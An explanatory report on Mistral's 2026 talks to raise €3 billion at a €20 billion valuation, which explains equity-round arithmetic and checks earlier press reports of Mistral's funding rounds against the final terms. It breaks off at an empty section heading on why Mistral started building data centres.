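# Mistral's 2026 talks to raise €3 billion at a €20 billion valuation

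## Mistral and how a funding round sets a company's value

On 12 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the French AI company Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push* (2026) relayed that day. The round closed on 8 September. Samsung Electronics led the round, and Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new cash, according to the company's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

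### What Mistral is and what it sells

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They had met as students at École Polytechnique, an engineering school outside the city. According to IBM's *What is Mistral AI?*, Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix came from Meta's AI division. Mensch is chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. Mistral's own history, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, says they founded the company because large technology firms had begun to close off their work in 2022. According to the same page, the first employee joined on 5 June 2023, the first funding round came on 13 June, and the first model, Mistral 7B, came out in late September. The earliest investors therefore valued the company before it had released anything.

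Most of Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the model on their own machines. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, has 128 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4, from October, has a trillion. Mistral keeps some other models closed, including the current version of Codestral, which writes computer code.

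Mistral gives away much of its main product, so it charges for other products and services. Vibe, formerly Le Chat, is an assistant for research, document analysis and programming. Studio is the console where software developers test Mistral's models and build applications on them. Mistral's *Platform overview* suggests that most organisations use both, with office staff in Vibe and developers in Studio. Mistral also runs models for customers on its own cloud and rents out dedicated AI chips in Europe.

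Mistral also does custom work, using its Forge product to help organisations train models on their own data. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* lists licence fees, data pipelines and embedded AI scientists as Forge's sources of income. One customer, a hedge fund, wanted a model that could handle a private programming language that the fund would never expose to an outside cloud service. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, writing for EQT, the investment firm that manages one of the September round's co-lead funds, emphasise the engineers Mistral places inside customers' teams. Their text is marketing, but the use of these engineers matters for Mistral's finances because expanding custom work requires more new staff than expanding software subscriptions.

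Mistral's customers are mostly large organisations with confidential data. In September the company counted more than 125 enterprise customers, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. On its home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, Mistral also claims NATO and more than 20 national government bodies as customers. "Sovereign AI" is the industry's term for AI whose data, models and computers stay under the control of the customer or country that uses it.

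### How an equity round works

In an equity round, a company creates and sells new shares. The cash goes to the company, not to its existing shareholders, who then own a smaller percentage of a company with more cash. Rounds are named by their order. Mistral sold shares in a seed round in June 2023, then in Series A, B and C between December 2023 and September 2025, and the September 2026 round was its Series D.

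A funding round usually needs a lead investor, who negotiates the price and terms and tends to invest the most. The other investors then join on much the same terms. The British law firm Lewis Silkin has seen fewer investors willing to take the lead role explicitly, and its *Who is looking out for the interests of the founders* (2026) warns that without a lead it can be hard to keep several large investors aligned.

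The lead investor and the company first set out the deal in a short document called a term sheet. According to the British Business Bank's *What is a Term sheet?*, it typically gives the valuation before and after the investment, the amount, the type of share and the price per share. A term sheet is mostly a statement of intent. *Terms and conditions of funding from shares*, a guide for businesses on the Scottish government's mygov.scot site, notes that term sheets are not legal documents, though they can become part of the contract. Lawyers then draft the binding agreements while the investors check the company's accounts, contracts and ownership. At the closing, the investors pay and the company issues the shares. Until then, the price or the amount can change, or the deal can fail. A news report of "talks" may refer to any stage of this process.

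### The arithmetic

A valuation is a share price multiplied by a number of shares. This holds even when nobody sets out to value anything: Lewis Silkin's *Show me the money* (2026) observes that when founders, friends and family buy shares at a set price, the company gets its first, informal valuation. In a larger round three formulas do most of the work:

- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new cash
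- new investors' share = new cash ÷ post-money valuation
- step-up = new pre-money valuation ÷ previous post-money valuation

The pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives. In an example from the American law firm Perkins Coie, a young company has 6 million shares, including those set aside for staff, and sells new ones at $0.50 each, so its pre-money valuation is $3 million. Selling 4 million new shares raises $2 million, which brings the post-money valuation to $5 million. The new investors own 40% of the company, whether measured in shares (4 million of 10 million) or dollars ($2 million of $5 million).

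Mistral's figures fit the second formula. ASML paid €1.3 billion in the September 2025 Series C at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, which works out to a stake of 11.1%. Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025) gave the stake as around 11%.

The step-up is the new round's pre-money valuation divided by the last round's post-money valuation. It uses these two figures because both count the same shares, provided the company has issued none between the rounds. The old post-money valuation is the number of shares times the old price, and the new pre-money valuation is the same number times the new price. The number of shares cancels, so the step-up equals the new share price divided by the old.

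A hypothetical company had 100 million shares and a post-money valuation of €5 billion after its last round. It now raises €2 billion at a post-money valuation of €10 billion.

| | Shares | Price per share | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last round | 100 million | €50 | €5 billion |
| Just before the new cash | 100 million | €80 | €8 billion |
| After the new cash | 125 million | €80 | €10 billion |

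The company's share price rose by 60%, from €50 to €80, so an investor from the last round has made 60% on paper. The step-up is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. A headline writer would report that the company had doubled in value, but €2 billion of the new €10 billion is cash that the investors have just paid in.

The example also shows dilution, the fall in existing shareholders' percentages when a company issues new shares. A founder with 10 million shares goes from owning 10% of the company to 8%, but the stake's value rises from €500 million to €800 million. Founders accept dilution when the share price is rising because of this gain. When the price is flat or falling, their percentage shrinks without it.

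The share price and the new investors' stake both depend on whether a reported valuation is pre-money or post-money, and early reports often leave this out. If the €10 billion in the example were pre-money, the share price really would have doubled, and the new investors would get 2/12 of the company, about 17%, for their €2 billion instead of 20%.

### What the formulas leave out

One omission is the option pool, the shares that a company sets aside for present and future staff. Investors generally count the whole pool as existing shares, including options not yet granted, and they expect the company to enlarge it just before closing, as Silicon Legal's *Women in Tech Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) explains. This timing means that the enlargement dilutes only the existing shareholders. If the invented company first adds 10 million shares to its pool, the €8 billion pre-money valuation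 covers 110 million shares and the price is about €73. The new investors still get their 20%, but the old shareholders' gain shrinks from 60% to 45%, and neither headline figure changes. For the same reason, the step-up only approximates the rise in the share price when a company has issued shares between rounds, for instance to pay for an acquisition.

A bigger distortion comes from special rights. Late investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that founders' and employees' common shares lack. A typical protection is the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. Suppose the invented company sells for €3 billion. If all shares had equal rights, the newest investors would receive 20% of that, or €600 million. With the right to be repaid first, they receive their full €2 billion, leaving €10 for each of the other 100 million shares. A share with that right is worth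 more than one without it, yet the post-money valuation is calculated as if all 125 million shares were worth the €80 that investors paid for preferred shares.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured how much share terms affect a company's value. They used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. About 30% of the companies had given recent investors priority over all others, 24% had given them a veto over a stock-market listing at a lower price, and 15% had guaranteed them a return at listing. After adjusting for such terms, they valued 65 of the 135 companies at less than $1 billion.

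These are model estimates, but at least one can be checked. The payments company Square had a private valuation of $6 billion, and the model put it at $2.2 billion. When Square listed in 2015, its value before the new money was $2.66 billion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). These findings don't provide a discount that could be applied to Mistral, because the sample is American and several years old, and Mistral disclosed the sum, valuation and investors when it announced its Series D, but no share terms. They are a good reason to read "€21 billion" as the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares.

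### A negotiated price

A listed company's share price comes from many buyers and sellers who trade every day and can read its published accounts, while the price in a private round comes from one negotiation over one block of new shares. In the invented example, investors bought a fifth of the company, and nobody tested what the other four-fifths would sell for.

Bargaining power can change such a price considerably. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Raising financial capital* (2020), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a founder who needs £100,000. While there is plenty of cash in the bank, the founder might sell 20% of the business for that amount, which implies a pre-money valuation of £400,000. If the founder waits seven months and is about to run out of cash, they might have to sell 50%, which lowers the pre-money valuation to £100,000. The founder's bargaining power can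 also raise the price when several investors compete for a place in a round, or when an investor wants something besides a return, such as a close relationship with a supplier.

A valuation from a funding round is better evidence of a company's worth than an analyst's guess, because investors have paid that price, usually after months of studying figures that outsiders never see. But it shows only what a few buyers would pay for particular shares with particular rights on one date, and it can become outdated quickly.

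### Shares, loans and customer contracts

Companies can raise money in ways besides selling equity, and news reports tend to combine the different kinds. For example, Sifted's *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say* (2026) calculated that the new round would bring Mistral's total funding to €6.5 billion, counting both debt and equity.

A company never has to repay equity, but it gives up ownership, which can end up costing more than a loan. If the invented company became worth €30 billion, the fifth it sold for €2 billion would be worth €6 billion, assuming no further dilution. A bank that had lent the €2 billion would get back €2 billion plus interest. Because the bank takes no share of the gains, it cares mainly about whether the borrower can pay on schedule, and it wants collateral or dependable income to lend against. Signed contracts and data centres full of chips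 suit a lender better than research does. Borrowing also doesn't change the formulas above, since it creates no new shares and the debt offsets the cash.

A company earns revenue from a customer contract by delivering what it sold, often over years and at considerable cost. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe but put no money into the September round. Microsoft's spending will count as revenue when Mistral supplies the computing. ASML is both a customer and a shareholder, and only its payments for Mistral's software are revenue.

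Investors in fast-growing companies often judge revenue by the annualised run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Companies often call a similar figure annual recurring revenue (ARR), although strictly that should cover only subscriptions and other repeating income. If the invented company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from €20 million in January to €60 million in December, it takes in €480 million over the year, but its December run rate is €720 million. At a valuation of €10 billion, its revenue multiple (valuation divided by revenue) is about 21 using the year's revenue and 14 using the run rate.

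The run rate is the more up-to-date measure of a growing business, but it assumes that every month will match the latest one, so one unusually large sale can inflate it. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft in September that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. If Mistral calculates this figure in the usual way, he was forecasting about $83 million in revenue for December, and revenue for all of 2026 would be well below $1 billion.

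## The June 2026 report of talks

On 12 June, Bloomberg reported that Mistral was in talks to raise €3 billion at a €20 billion valuation, citing people familiar with the discussions. They asked not to be named because the negotiations were private, according to Verdict. The talks were at an early stage, and Sifted noted that both the amount and the valuation could still change. According to TNW's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, Bloomberg's sources also thought the valuation might go higher if demand was strong. Mistral declined to comment.

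"Demand" here means how many shares investors want to buy. If they offer well over €3 billion, the company can sell more shares, raise the price or turn some investors away. The published accounts mention that the price might rise but not that it might fall. The people who hear about a private round this early are mostly the company, its advisers, its existing shareholders and the investors they have approached, and several of these benefit from reports that the price is rising. Readers could not know which of them had talked to Bloomberg. This is a reason to treat €20 billion as an asking price, but not to think the talks were invented.

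### What was missing, and who filled it in

Bloomberg did not name any possible investors, as SiliconANGLE pointed out the same day. The articles that relayed the report do not cite Bloomberg's sources on what the money was for, or specify whether the €20 billion valuation included the new money.

Reporters made reasonable guesses about who might invest and how Mistral would use the money, but none of these guesses came from anyone in the talks. SiliconANGLE suggested that ASML might take part, because existing shareholders often join late-stage rounds, and that Mistral might spend the money on its new models for engineers. PYMNTS's *Mistral Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build European AI Infrastructure* gives a purpose in its headline, but the article says only that Mistral has focused on providing AI infrastructure to European governments and companies. TNW wrote that Mistral needed the cash to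 keep pace with far richer rivals.

Most of the other coverage repeated Bloomberg's report. Verdict, The Decoder's *Mistral AI seeks 3 billion euros to fund its European AI push* and the South Korean outlet Digital Today gave the same two figures with some background on the company. PYMNTS asked Mistral for comment and got no immediate reply. Sifted calculated how much Mistral would have raised in total after the round. The €20 billion figure in all seven of these outlets came from a single report based on unnamed sources.

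In July, reporters named possible investors. Euronext's *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* reported Samsung's interest, and Sifted was the first to report that a European Union fund managed by EQT might lead or co-lead the round, as its podcast episode *Inside Mistral’s monster fundraise and Palantir-like repositioning* recounts. These reports supported the June figures much better than more rewrites of the June story would have.

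### Two readings of €20 billion

The €20 billion valuation isn't labelled as pre-money or post-money, which matters because €3 billion is large by comparison. The French state investor Caisse des Dépôts gives the €11.7 billion valuation from the ASML round as post-money in *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). From that starting point, the two possible meanings of the June figure work out as follows.

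| | If €20 billion was post-money | If €20 billion was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | €17 billion | €20 billion |
| Post-money valuation | €20 billion | €23 billion |
| New investors' share | 15% | about 13% |
| Step-up on €11.7 billion | about 1.45 | about 1.71 |
| Value of the shares ASML bought for €1.3 billion | about €1.9 billion | about €2.2 billion |

A €20 billion valuation would be 71% higher than €11.7 billion, so TNW, SiliconANGLE and Digital Today were generous in writing that it would "nearly double". If the €20 billion included the new cash, earlier investors' shares would have risen by only about 45%. For the share price to double, Mistral would have needed a pre-money valuation of €23.4 billion, or €26.4 billion post-money.

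Mistral also bought two companies in the first half of 2026. If it paid for either partly in new shares, the gain per share would be slightly smaller than the table shows.

The €20 billion valuation is more likely to be post-money than pre-money. Mistral had announced its previous valuation as post-money, and reporters compared the two figures directly, which makes most sense if both are post-money. This is only weak evidence, because reporters often make that comparison without checking. The label is also easily omitted. Sifted's article, for example, labels the latest valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic as post-money but leaves Mistral's unlabelled.

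The final valuation of "more than €21 billion" post-money doesn't settle whether the June figure was pre-money or post-money either, because it falls between the two possibilities. If the June figure was post-money, the valuation rose a little over the summer, as Bloomberg's sources had said it might. If it was pre-money, the final valuation was lower than the one discussed in June. The first explanation is simpler and fits the sources' caveat, but the second is quite possible because negotiations ran for another three months.

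### How much Mistral had already raised

Sifted reported that the new round would bring the total Mistral has raised to €6.5 billion, which implies €3.5 billion before the round. Digital Today put the earlier total at about $4 billion, which agrees with Sifted's figure after currency conversion.

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists four rounds before the Series D, totalling €2.79 billion: €105 million, €385 million, €600 million and €1.7 billion. The Financial Times reported that €132 million of the €600 million Series B was debt, according to *Mistral AI raises €600 million needed to realise AI ambitions* (van Best, 2024). Mistral also borrowed $830 million (about €720 million at June's exchange rate) earlier in 2026 to start building data centres.

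| | Equity | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Seed round, June 2023 | €105 million | |
| Series A, December 2023 | €385 million | |
| Series B, June 2024 | €468 million | €132 million |
| Series C, September 2025 | €1,700 million | |
| Data-centre loan, 2026 | | about €720 million |
| Total | €2,658 million | about €850 million |

The combined total is about €3.5 billion, or just over $4 billion. Counting only shares, it is about €2.7 billion, or $3.1 billion. The "$3.5 billion" in several June headlines is the new round converted into dollars, not the €3.5 billion that Mistral had raised before it.

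Smaller differences come from what each list includes. ONE's *Mistral AI*, an entry in a start-up database on a Spanish government site, gives a total of €973 million up to 2024. It leaves out the Series B debt and includes another €15 million of Series A money that Orrick's list doesn't show separately. Adding that €15 million would barely change the totals above.

In June, Mistral was looking to sell €3 billion of new shares, more than it had sold in all its earlier rounds combined. Lenders had supplied about a quarter of the money it had raised up to then.

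### What Mistral was doing in those weeks

In the month before the report, Mistral bought a company, launched a line of engineering products and talked to banks about a security model. Its chief executive also discussed making chips. Reporters used all of this to explain why Mistral wanted €3 billion.

Mistral bought Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up that builds models of physical processes. Emmi AI (2026) announced the deal on 19 May. Its founders set it up in Linz, though TNW's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) places it in Vienna. Mistral did not disclose the price. According to TNW, this was Mistral's second announced acquisition of the year, after the cloud-infrastructure company Koyeb in February. TNW also reports that Emmi raised €15 million in 2025, which the local press called Austria's largest funding round of that year. More than 30 researchers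 and engineers were to move to Mistral, according to Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026).

Emmi's technology speeds up engineering simulations. Engineers normally work out how air flows over a wing or how heat spreads through a chip with software that divides the object into millions of small pieces and solves the equations of physics for each one. Mistral AI's *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026), published on 27 May, says this takes hours to weeks for each version of a design, so engineers try a handful of versions when they would like to try thousands. Physics AI trains a model on the results of past simulations. Given a new shape and its operating conditions, the model predicts the whole pattern of flow, heat or stress in seconds on a single graphics processor. Engineers can then screen many designs quickly and use the slow method only to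 check the best ones and to handle unusual cases.

The faster method loses some detail, as TNW explains in its article on the purchase. Mistral writes a lot about speed in its post but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell from it how often an engineer would have to go back to the slow method. The post lists ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners. ASML was Mistral's largest shareholder, a customer and a partner in the new product line, so SiliconANGLE's guess that it might invest again was reasonable.

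Mistral's second project was a model to find security flaws in banks' software. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg story from mid-May, described it as an answer to Mythos, a model that finds such flaws very quickly and that Anthropic, its developer, had opened only to selected partners. One of Bloomberg's sources said Mistral was already helping banking customers look for vulnerabilities before Mythos appeared, and now wanted a standard product it could sell more widely. The story gave no release date, and it was unclear how the model would compare with Mythos.

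Mensch made the case for it publicly at a hearing in France's National Assembly that week. "You can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos," he said, because France would then depend irreversibly on a foreign supplier. He also called the discussion around Mythos "fear-mongering" and said that existing models from Mistral and others could already find vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible, since someone can worry about who controls a tool without believing the most alarming accounts of what it can do. Both also suit Mistral's commercial interests, because it sells an alternative.

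The May story offers a small test of this kind of reporting because, like the June one, it relied on unnamed sources, and Mistral declined to comment on it. By late May, BNP Paribas and Mistral had spoken publicly about working together on bank security, as heise online's *European answer to Mythos* reported. TNW's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* described the bank's involvement as the most concrete sign yet that European banks would back such a product. So Mistral's refusal to comment had not meant that Bloomberg was wrong. But a product under discussion with customers is easier to confirm than a price under negotiation, and the June report would need more than this to support it.

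Mensch's remarks about chips were much vaguer than the coverage suggested. He told CNBC that the company was "not ruling it out", that owning chips "should come at some point" and that for now Mistral relied on Nvidia and was "testing a few things here and there". He argued that chips designed for Mistral's needs could make it much cheaper to run its models for customers. NDTV's *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA, Plans To Design Its Own Computer* quotes these remarks under a headline that presents them as a plan. TNW's article of 12 June said that Mensch had made them "this week", at about the same time as the funding news, but Digital Today dates CNBC's report to 28 May, two weeks earlier.

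Any link between these projects and the funding round is the reporters' inference. The engineering models seem too inexpensive to explain a round of this size. Emmi's entire 2025 round was 0.5% of €3 billion, and even a much larger team would use only a small part of the money. Competition could raise the cost. SiliconANGLE reported that Prometheus, a company launched by Jeff Bezos to automate many of the same engineering tasks, had raised $12 billion that week, more than three times what Mistral was seeking. But nobody reported that Mistral planned to spend on that scale. A full chip programme could also cost a great deal, but Mensch had described only a few tests.

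Data centres are a better match for the size of the raise. Digital Today reported in late May that Mistral was investing a total of €4 billion in data centres in France and Sweden, so PYMNTS's headline probably came closest to the main use of the money. When the round closed, Orrick listed its purposes as research, computing capacity for training models, infrastructure and commercial growth. That list could cover almost anything Mistral does, but it doesn't single out engineering models, bank security or chips.

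The report's timing is weak evidence that any particular announcement led to the talks. Mistral bought Koyeb in February, introduced Forge in March and released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April, so a report of funding talks in almost any month of 2026 would have come soon after an announcement that seemed to explain it.

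## Earlier reports of Mistral's talks and the rounds that followed, 2023 to 2025

Mistral had sold shares in four rounds before June 2026, and journalists had reported on the talks that preceded at least two of them. Comparing those reports with the terms Mistral later announced gives a rough idea of how reliable an early figure like €20 billion is.

Later accounts of Mistral's two 2023 rounds give only the final terms, so they are little help in comparing reported talks with results. Invezz (2025) puts Mistral's valuation at $260 million in the June seed round, when it raised €105 million. In December the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the €385 million Series A at a valuation of $2 billion, almost eight times as high. Several dated reports cover the next two rounds.

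### The Series B in 2024

On 16 April 2024, the American news site The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, reported that Mistral was in talks to raise money at a $5 billion valuation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source LLM startup Mistral AI reportedly seeking new funding at $5B valuation* (2024), the company might raise several hundred million dollars, but it was unclear from whom.

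The Financial Times soon reported, in a text carried by OODA Loop as *Mistral in talks to raise €500mn at €5bn valuation*, that several investors had approached Mistral only four months after its Series A. The founders were considering their options and, if they went ahead, would probably raise up to €500 million at a valuation of €5 billion or more. On 9 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI reportedly seeking to raise $600M at $6B valuation* (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported higher figures of $600 million at a $6 billion valuation. The Journal expected two existing shareholders, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, to be among the largest contributors.

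Mistral announced its €600 million Series B on 11 June, eight weeks after the first report. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €1.7 Billion Series* (2025) gives the post-money valuation as €5.8 billion. General Catalyst led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI raises $2B led by semiconductor equipment maker ASML* (2025).

The Journal's $6 billion, worth about €5.6 billion at the time, was slightly below the final valuation. The Information's $5 billion was worth about €4.7 billion, and the final valuation was 23% higher. SiliconANGLE suggested in May that investors' interest might have grown since April, which is plausible because investors were approaching Mistral. But the difference may also come partly from whether the reported valuations included the new investment. If the Financial Times' €5 billion was pre-money, adding about €600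 million of new cash gives the Journal's €5.6 billion, and the share price had not changed between the two reports.

The amount also changed less than it seems. Without the debt, the Series B comes to roughly €468 million, within the "as much as €500mn" that the Financial Times reported.

### The Series C in 2025

In the first of the 2025 reports, on 8 July, Bloomberg said Mistral was in talks to raise up to $1 billion in equity from several investors, including the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Bloomberg Law's *Mistral in Talks With MGX, Others to Raise Up to $1 Billion* (2025) adds that Mistral was seeking hundreds of millions of euros in loans from French lenders. Bloomberg's sources called the talks preliminary and could not say what the valuation would be. The loans would help pay for Mistral Compute, the company's new cloud service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI in talks with MGX on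 $1B equity financing round* (2025).

On 1 August the Financial Times reported that Mistral was still seeking $1 billion, and gave a valuation of $10 billion. Reuters relayed the report in *Mistral in talks with VCs, Abu Dhabi's MGX to raise funds*. The report again named MGX, this time alongside venture capital firms.

A month later, on 3 September, Bloomberg reported that Mistral was finalising a much larger deal, a €2 billion investment at a €12 billion ($14 billion) valuation. The TechCrunch article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Mistral, the French AI giant, is reportedly on the cusp of securing* (2025) describes that valuation as post-money. The next day Leprince-Ringuet (2025), in *Mistral set to close funding round at €11.6bn valuation*, cited two sources for a slightly lower post-money figure. She also reported that the lead would be a strategic investor, meaning a company with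 business as well as financial reasons to invest, and not a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund.

Reuters identified that investor on 7 September. ASML would put in €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion round, according to NL Times' *ASML to become top shareholder in French startup Mistral AI* (2025). Saifutdinova, also relaying Reuters, gave the valuation as €10 billion. On 9 September, Mistral confirmed the size of the round and ASML's share of it, and announced a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. Subtracting the €1.7 billion raised gives a pre-money valuation of €10 billion, which matches the Reuters figure.

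Leprince-Ringuet and SiliconANGLE both wrote that Mistral's valuation had more than doubled since the Series B, which is true of the post-money figures. The same subtraction gives a pre-money valuation of €10 billion, about 1.7 times the Series B's post-money €5.8 billion, so shares bought in 2024 had gained roughly 70% on paper.

According to the announcement on Caisse des Dépôts' site, the investment firm DST Global took part alongside ASML, as did six existing shareholders: Andreessen Horowitz, Bpifrance, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Lightspeed and Nvidia. MGX isn't on the list of investors, and the announcement doesn't mention the French loans.

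### How far the terms moved

The table converts dollar figures at the exchange rates of the time.

| Report | Amount | Valuation | Time before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 16 April 2024 | several hundred million dollars | $5 billion (€4.7 billion) | 8 weeks |
| Financial Times, April 2024 | up to €500 million | €5 billion or more | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Wall Street Journal, 9 May 2024 | $600 million (€560 million) | $6 billion (€5.6 billion) | 5 weeks |
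| Series B as announced, 11 June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion | |
| Bloomberg, 8 July 2025 | up to $1 billion (€850 million), plus loans | not known | 9 weeks |
| Financial Times, 1 August 2025 | $1 billion (€870 million) | $10 billion (€8.7 billion) | 6 weeks |
| Bloomberg, 3 September 2025 | €2 billion | €12 billion | 6 days |
| Sifted, 4 September 2025 | | €11.6 billion | 5 days |
| Reuters, 7 September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €10 billion (pre-money) | 2 days |
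| Series C as announced, 9 September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | |

The amount changed the most. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025, twice what Bloomberg had reported in July. ASML's investment alone was larger than the entire July figure, while the other investors together put in €400 million, less than half that figure. Bloomberg's report may therefore have been correct in July, before ASML's investment changed the round. The only downward correction came at the end, when the final amount was €1.7 billion rather than the reported €2 billion.

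The first valuation reported for each round was too low, by about a fifth of the final figure in 2024 and a quarter in 2025. Part of the 2025 increase was the extra cash. Mistral's final pre-money valuation was 15% above the Financial Times' August figure if that figure was pre-money, or 28% above if it was post-money. The valuations reported in the last week before the announcement were within 3% of the final one, if Reuters' figure is read as pre-money.

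The reports were less reliable about investors than about prices. General Catalyst led the Series B, as the Journal had suggested it might. But sources for two newspapers, more than three weeks apart, named MGX for a round in which it does not appear, and no report named ASML until two days before the announcement.

Based on these two cases, a reader in June 2026 could reasonably have guessed that Mistral would close a round within two or three months, at a valuation above the reported one. But only two of the four rounds allow this comparison, which is too few to establish a rule. Both closed while investors were paying rapidly rising prices for AI companies, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a reported valuation once those prices stop rising.

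Starting from completed rounds also leaves out talks that failed, many of which journalists may never have heard about. Some deals that are reported don't happen. An AFP article in Columbia Gorge News mentions months of rumours in 2025 about a takeover bid from Apple. Mensch repeatedly said that Mistral was not for sale, and no takeover followed. A Bloomberg analysis, which Gulf Times reprinted that September, reported preliminary talks with the German software company SAP about an investment, but SAP was not among the Series C investors.

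### What ASML got for €1.3 billion

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. When it announced the deal, ASML (2025) put its stake in Mistral at approximately 11% "on a fully diluted basis", which counts staff options and similar rights as if they were already shares. ASML supplied 76% of the round, and the other investors put in €400 million for another 3.4% of Mistral.

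The investment gave ASML little formal power. It received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, where its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, would advise on strategy and technology. Mistral can ignore that advice, whereas directors vote on the company's major decisions. Reuters' sources had expected ASML to get a seat on the board of directors, and iTiger's *Why ASML, which makes million-dollar machines, is buying a stake* still put Dassen on the board after the announcement. Paul Murphy, a partner at Lightspeed, sat on the board, according to Gulf Times.

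Mistral also said that its three founders together kept majority control, as Columbia Gorge News reported. They probably didn't do so by owning most of the shares. Dilution compounds from round to round. Even if the valuations from 2023 were pre-money, which is the reading kindest to the founders, the earliest shareholders' remaining share is:

70% (after the seed round) × 84% (Series A) × 92% (Series B) × 85% (Series C) ≈ 46%

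That 46% would have to include the staff's shares as well as the founders'. The 2023 valuations come from press reports and could be wrong, but unless they are far off, the founders' control must come from extra voting rights or an agreement with other shareholders.

### Why a maker of chip machines invested

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, explained the technical reason in *ASML CEO*, an interview with the Dutch financial newspaper FD. Each ASML machine produces about a terabyte of data a day, and the company's existing software and machine learning models could use only part of it. Better models might let a machine correct itself faster. Fouquet and Mensch had settled on metrology as a place to begin, according to Gulf Times. Metrology systems measure wafers for errors and contamination during production, and they generate more data than ASML could analyse. Very small disturbances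 matter in this work. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge implications.

Fouquet said he chose Mistral for confidentiality. He told FD that ASML would never let its own or its customers' data leave the company, so it needed a partner willing to adapt a model and run it inside ASML. This was already Mistral's business model. In the annual report, Dassen said that Mistral had a good model for writing software and that its staff understood how ASML's engineers worked.

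These are good reasons to hire Mistral, but they don't explain why ASML needed to own a ninth of it. When the companies announced the deal, Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, objected that thousands of large companies use AI in product development without buying shares in the developers, and that ASML could have done the same. He thought the main motive was geopolitical, to support a European AI company. Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform, likewise called the deal a bet on "a sovereign tech ecosystem". Other analysts said the practical benefits remained to be seen, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI Prospects Improve with ASML Stake in France's Mistral* (2025).

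"Sovereignty has never been the goal," Fouquet told FD, though he was happy if the deal contributed to it. ASML had commercial reasons to deny a political motive, since it sells to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States and tries to stay neutral among their governments. But two days before the announcement, Reuters' sources had said the investment was meant to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Van Gerven (2025), in *The Mistral deal*, doubted that the commercial and political motives could be separated, because greater European autonomy would be good for ASML's business.

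Fouquet argued that owning a stake in Mistral would let ASML share in the gain if their work together made Mistral more valuable, which an ordinary customer could not do. He also expected all AI models to become similar in the long run, which weakens this argument, because a company usually struggles to charge much for a product that resembles everyone else's. The investment makes more sense as a bet on Mistral's custom work inside large companies than as a bet on its models. Takumi Okano of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that the stake could also help ASML diversify, since the company depends entirely on lithography and chips may be nearing the limit of how small they can get.

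ASML could easily afford to lose its investment in Mistral, which was about 12% of the €11 billion in free cash flow that ASML generated in 2025. It returned €8.5 billion to its shareholders in the same year.

In its audited accounts for the year, ASML (2025) valued its Mistral stake at €1,736.7 million at the end of December, a third more than it had paid less than four months earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from a €416 million upward revaluation, which ASML did not count in its profit. Dividing the year-end value by ASML's 11.1% stake gives about €15.6 billion for all of Mistral. Mistral had not held another round by then, so this was an estimate rather than a negotiated price. ASML signed the accounts on 25 February 2026, so it had already valued Mistral well above €11.7 billion more than three months before Bloomberg reported talks at €20 billion.

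## Data centres, bank debt and the Microsoft contract

An AI company needs chips for training, which sets a model's parameters by running it over huge amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. It can rent the chips for both. In early 2026 Mistral still ran some of its services on servers belonging to large American cloud companies, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Building data centres takes far more money up front than renting, and Mistral's decision to build is probably the main reason it sought to raise billions.

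### Why Mistral started building

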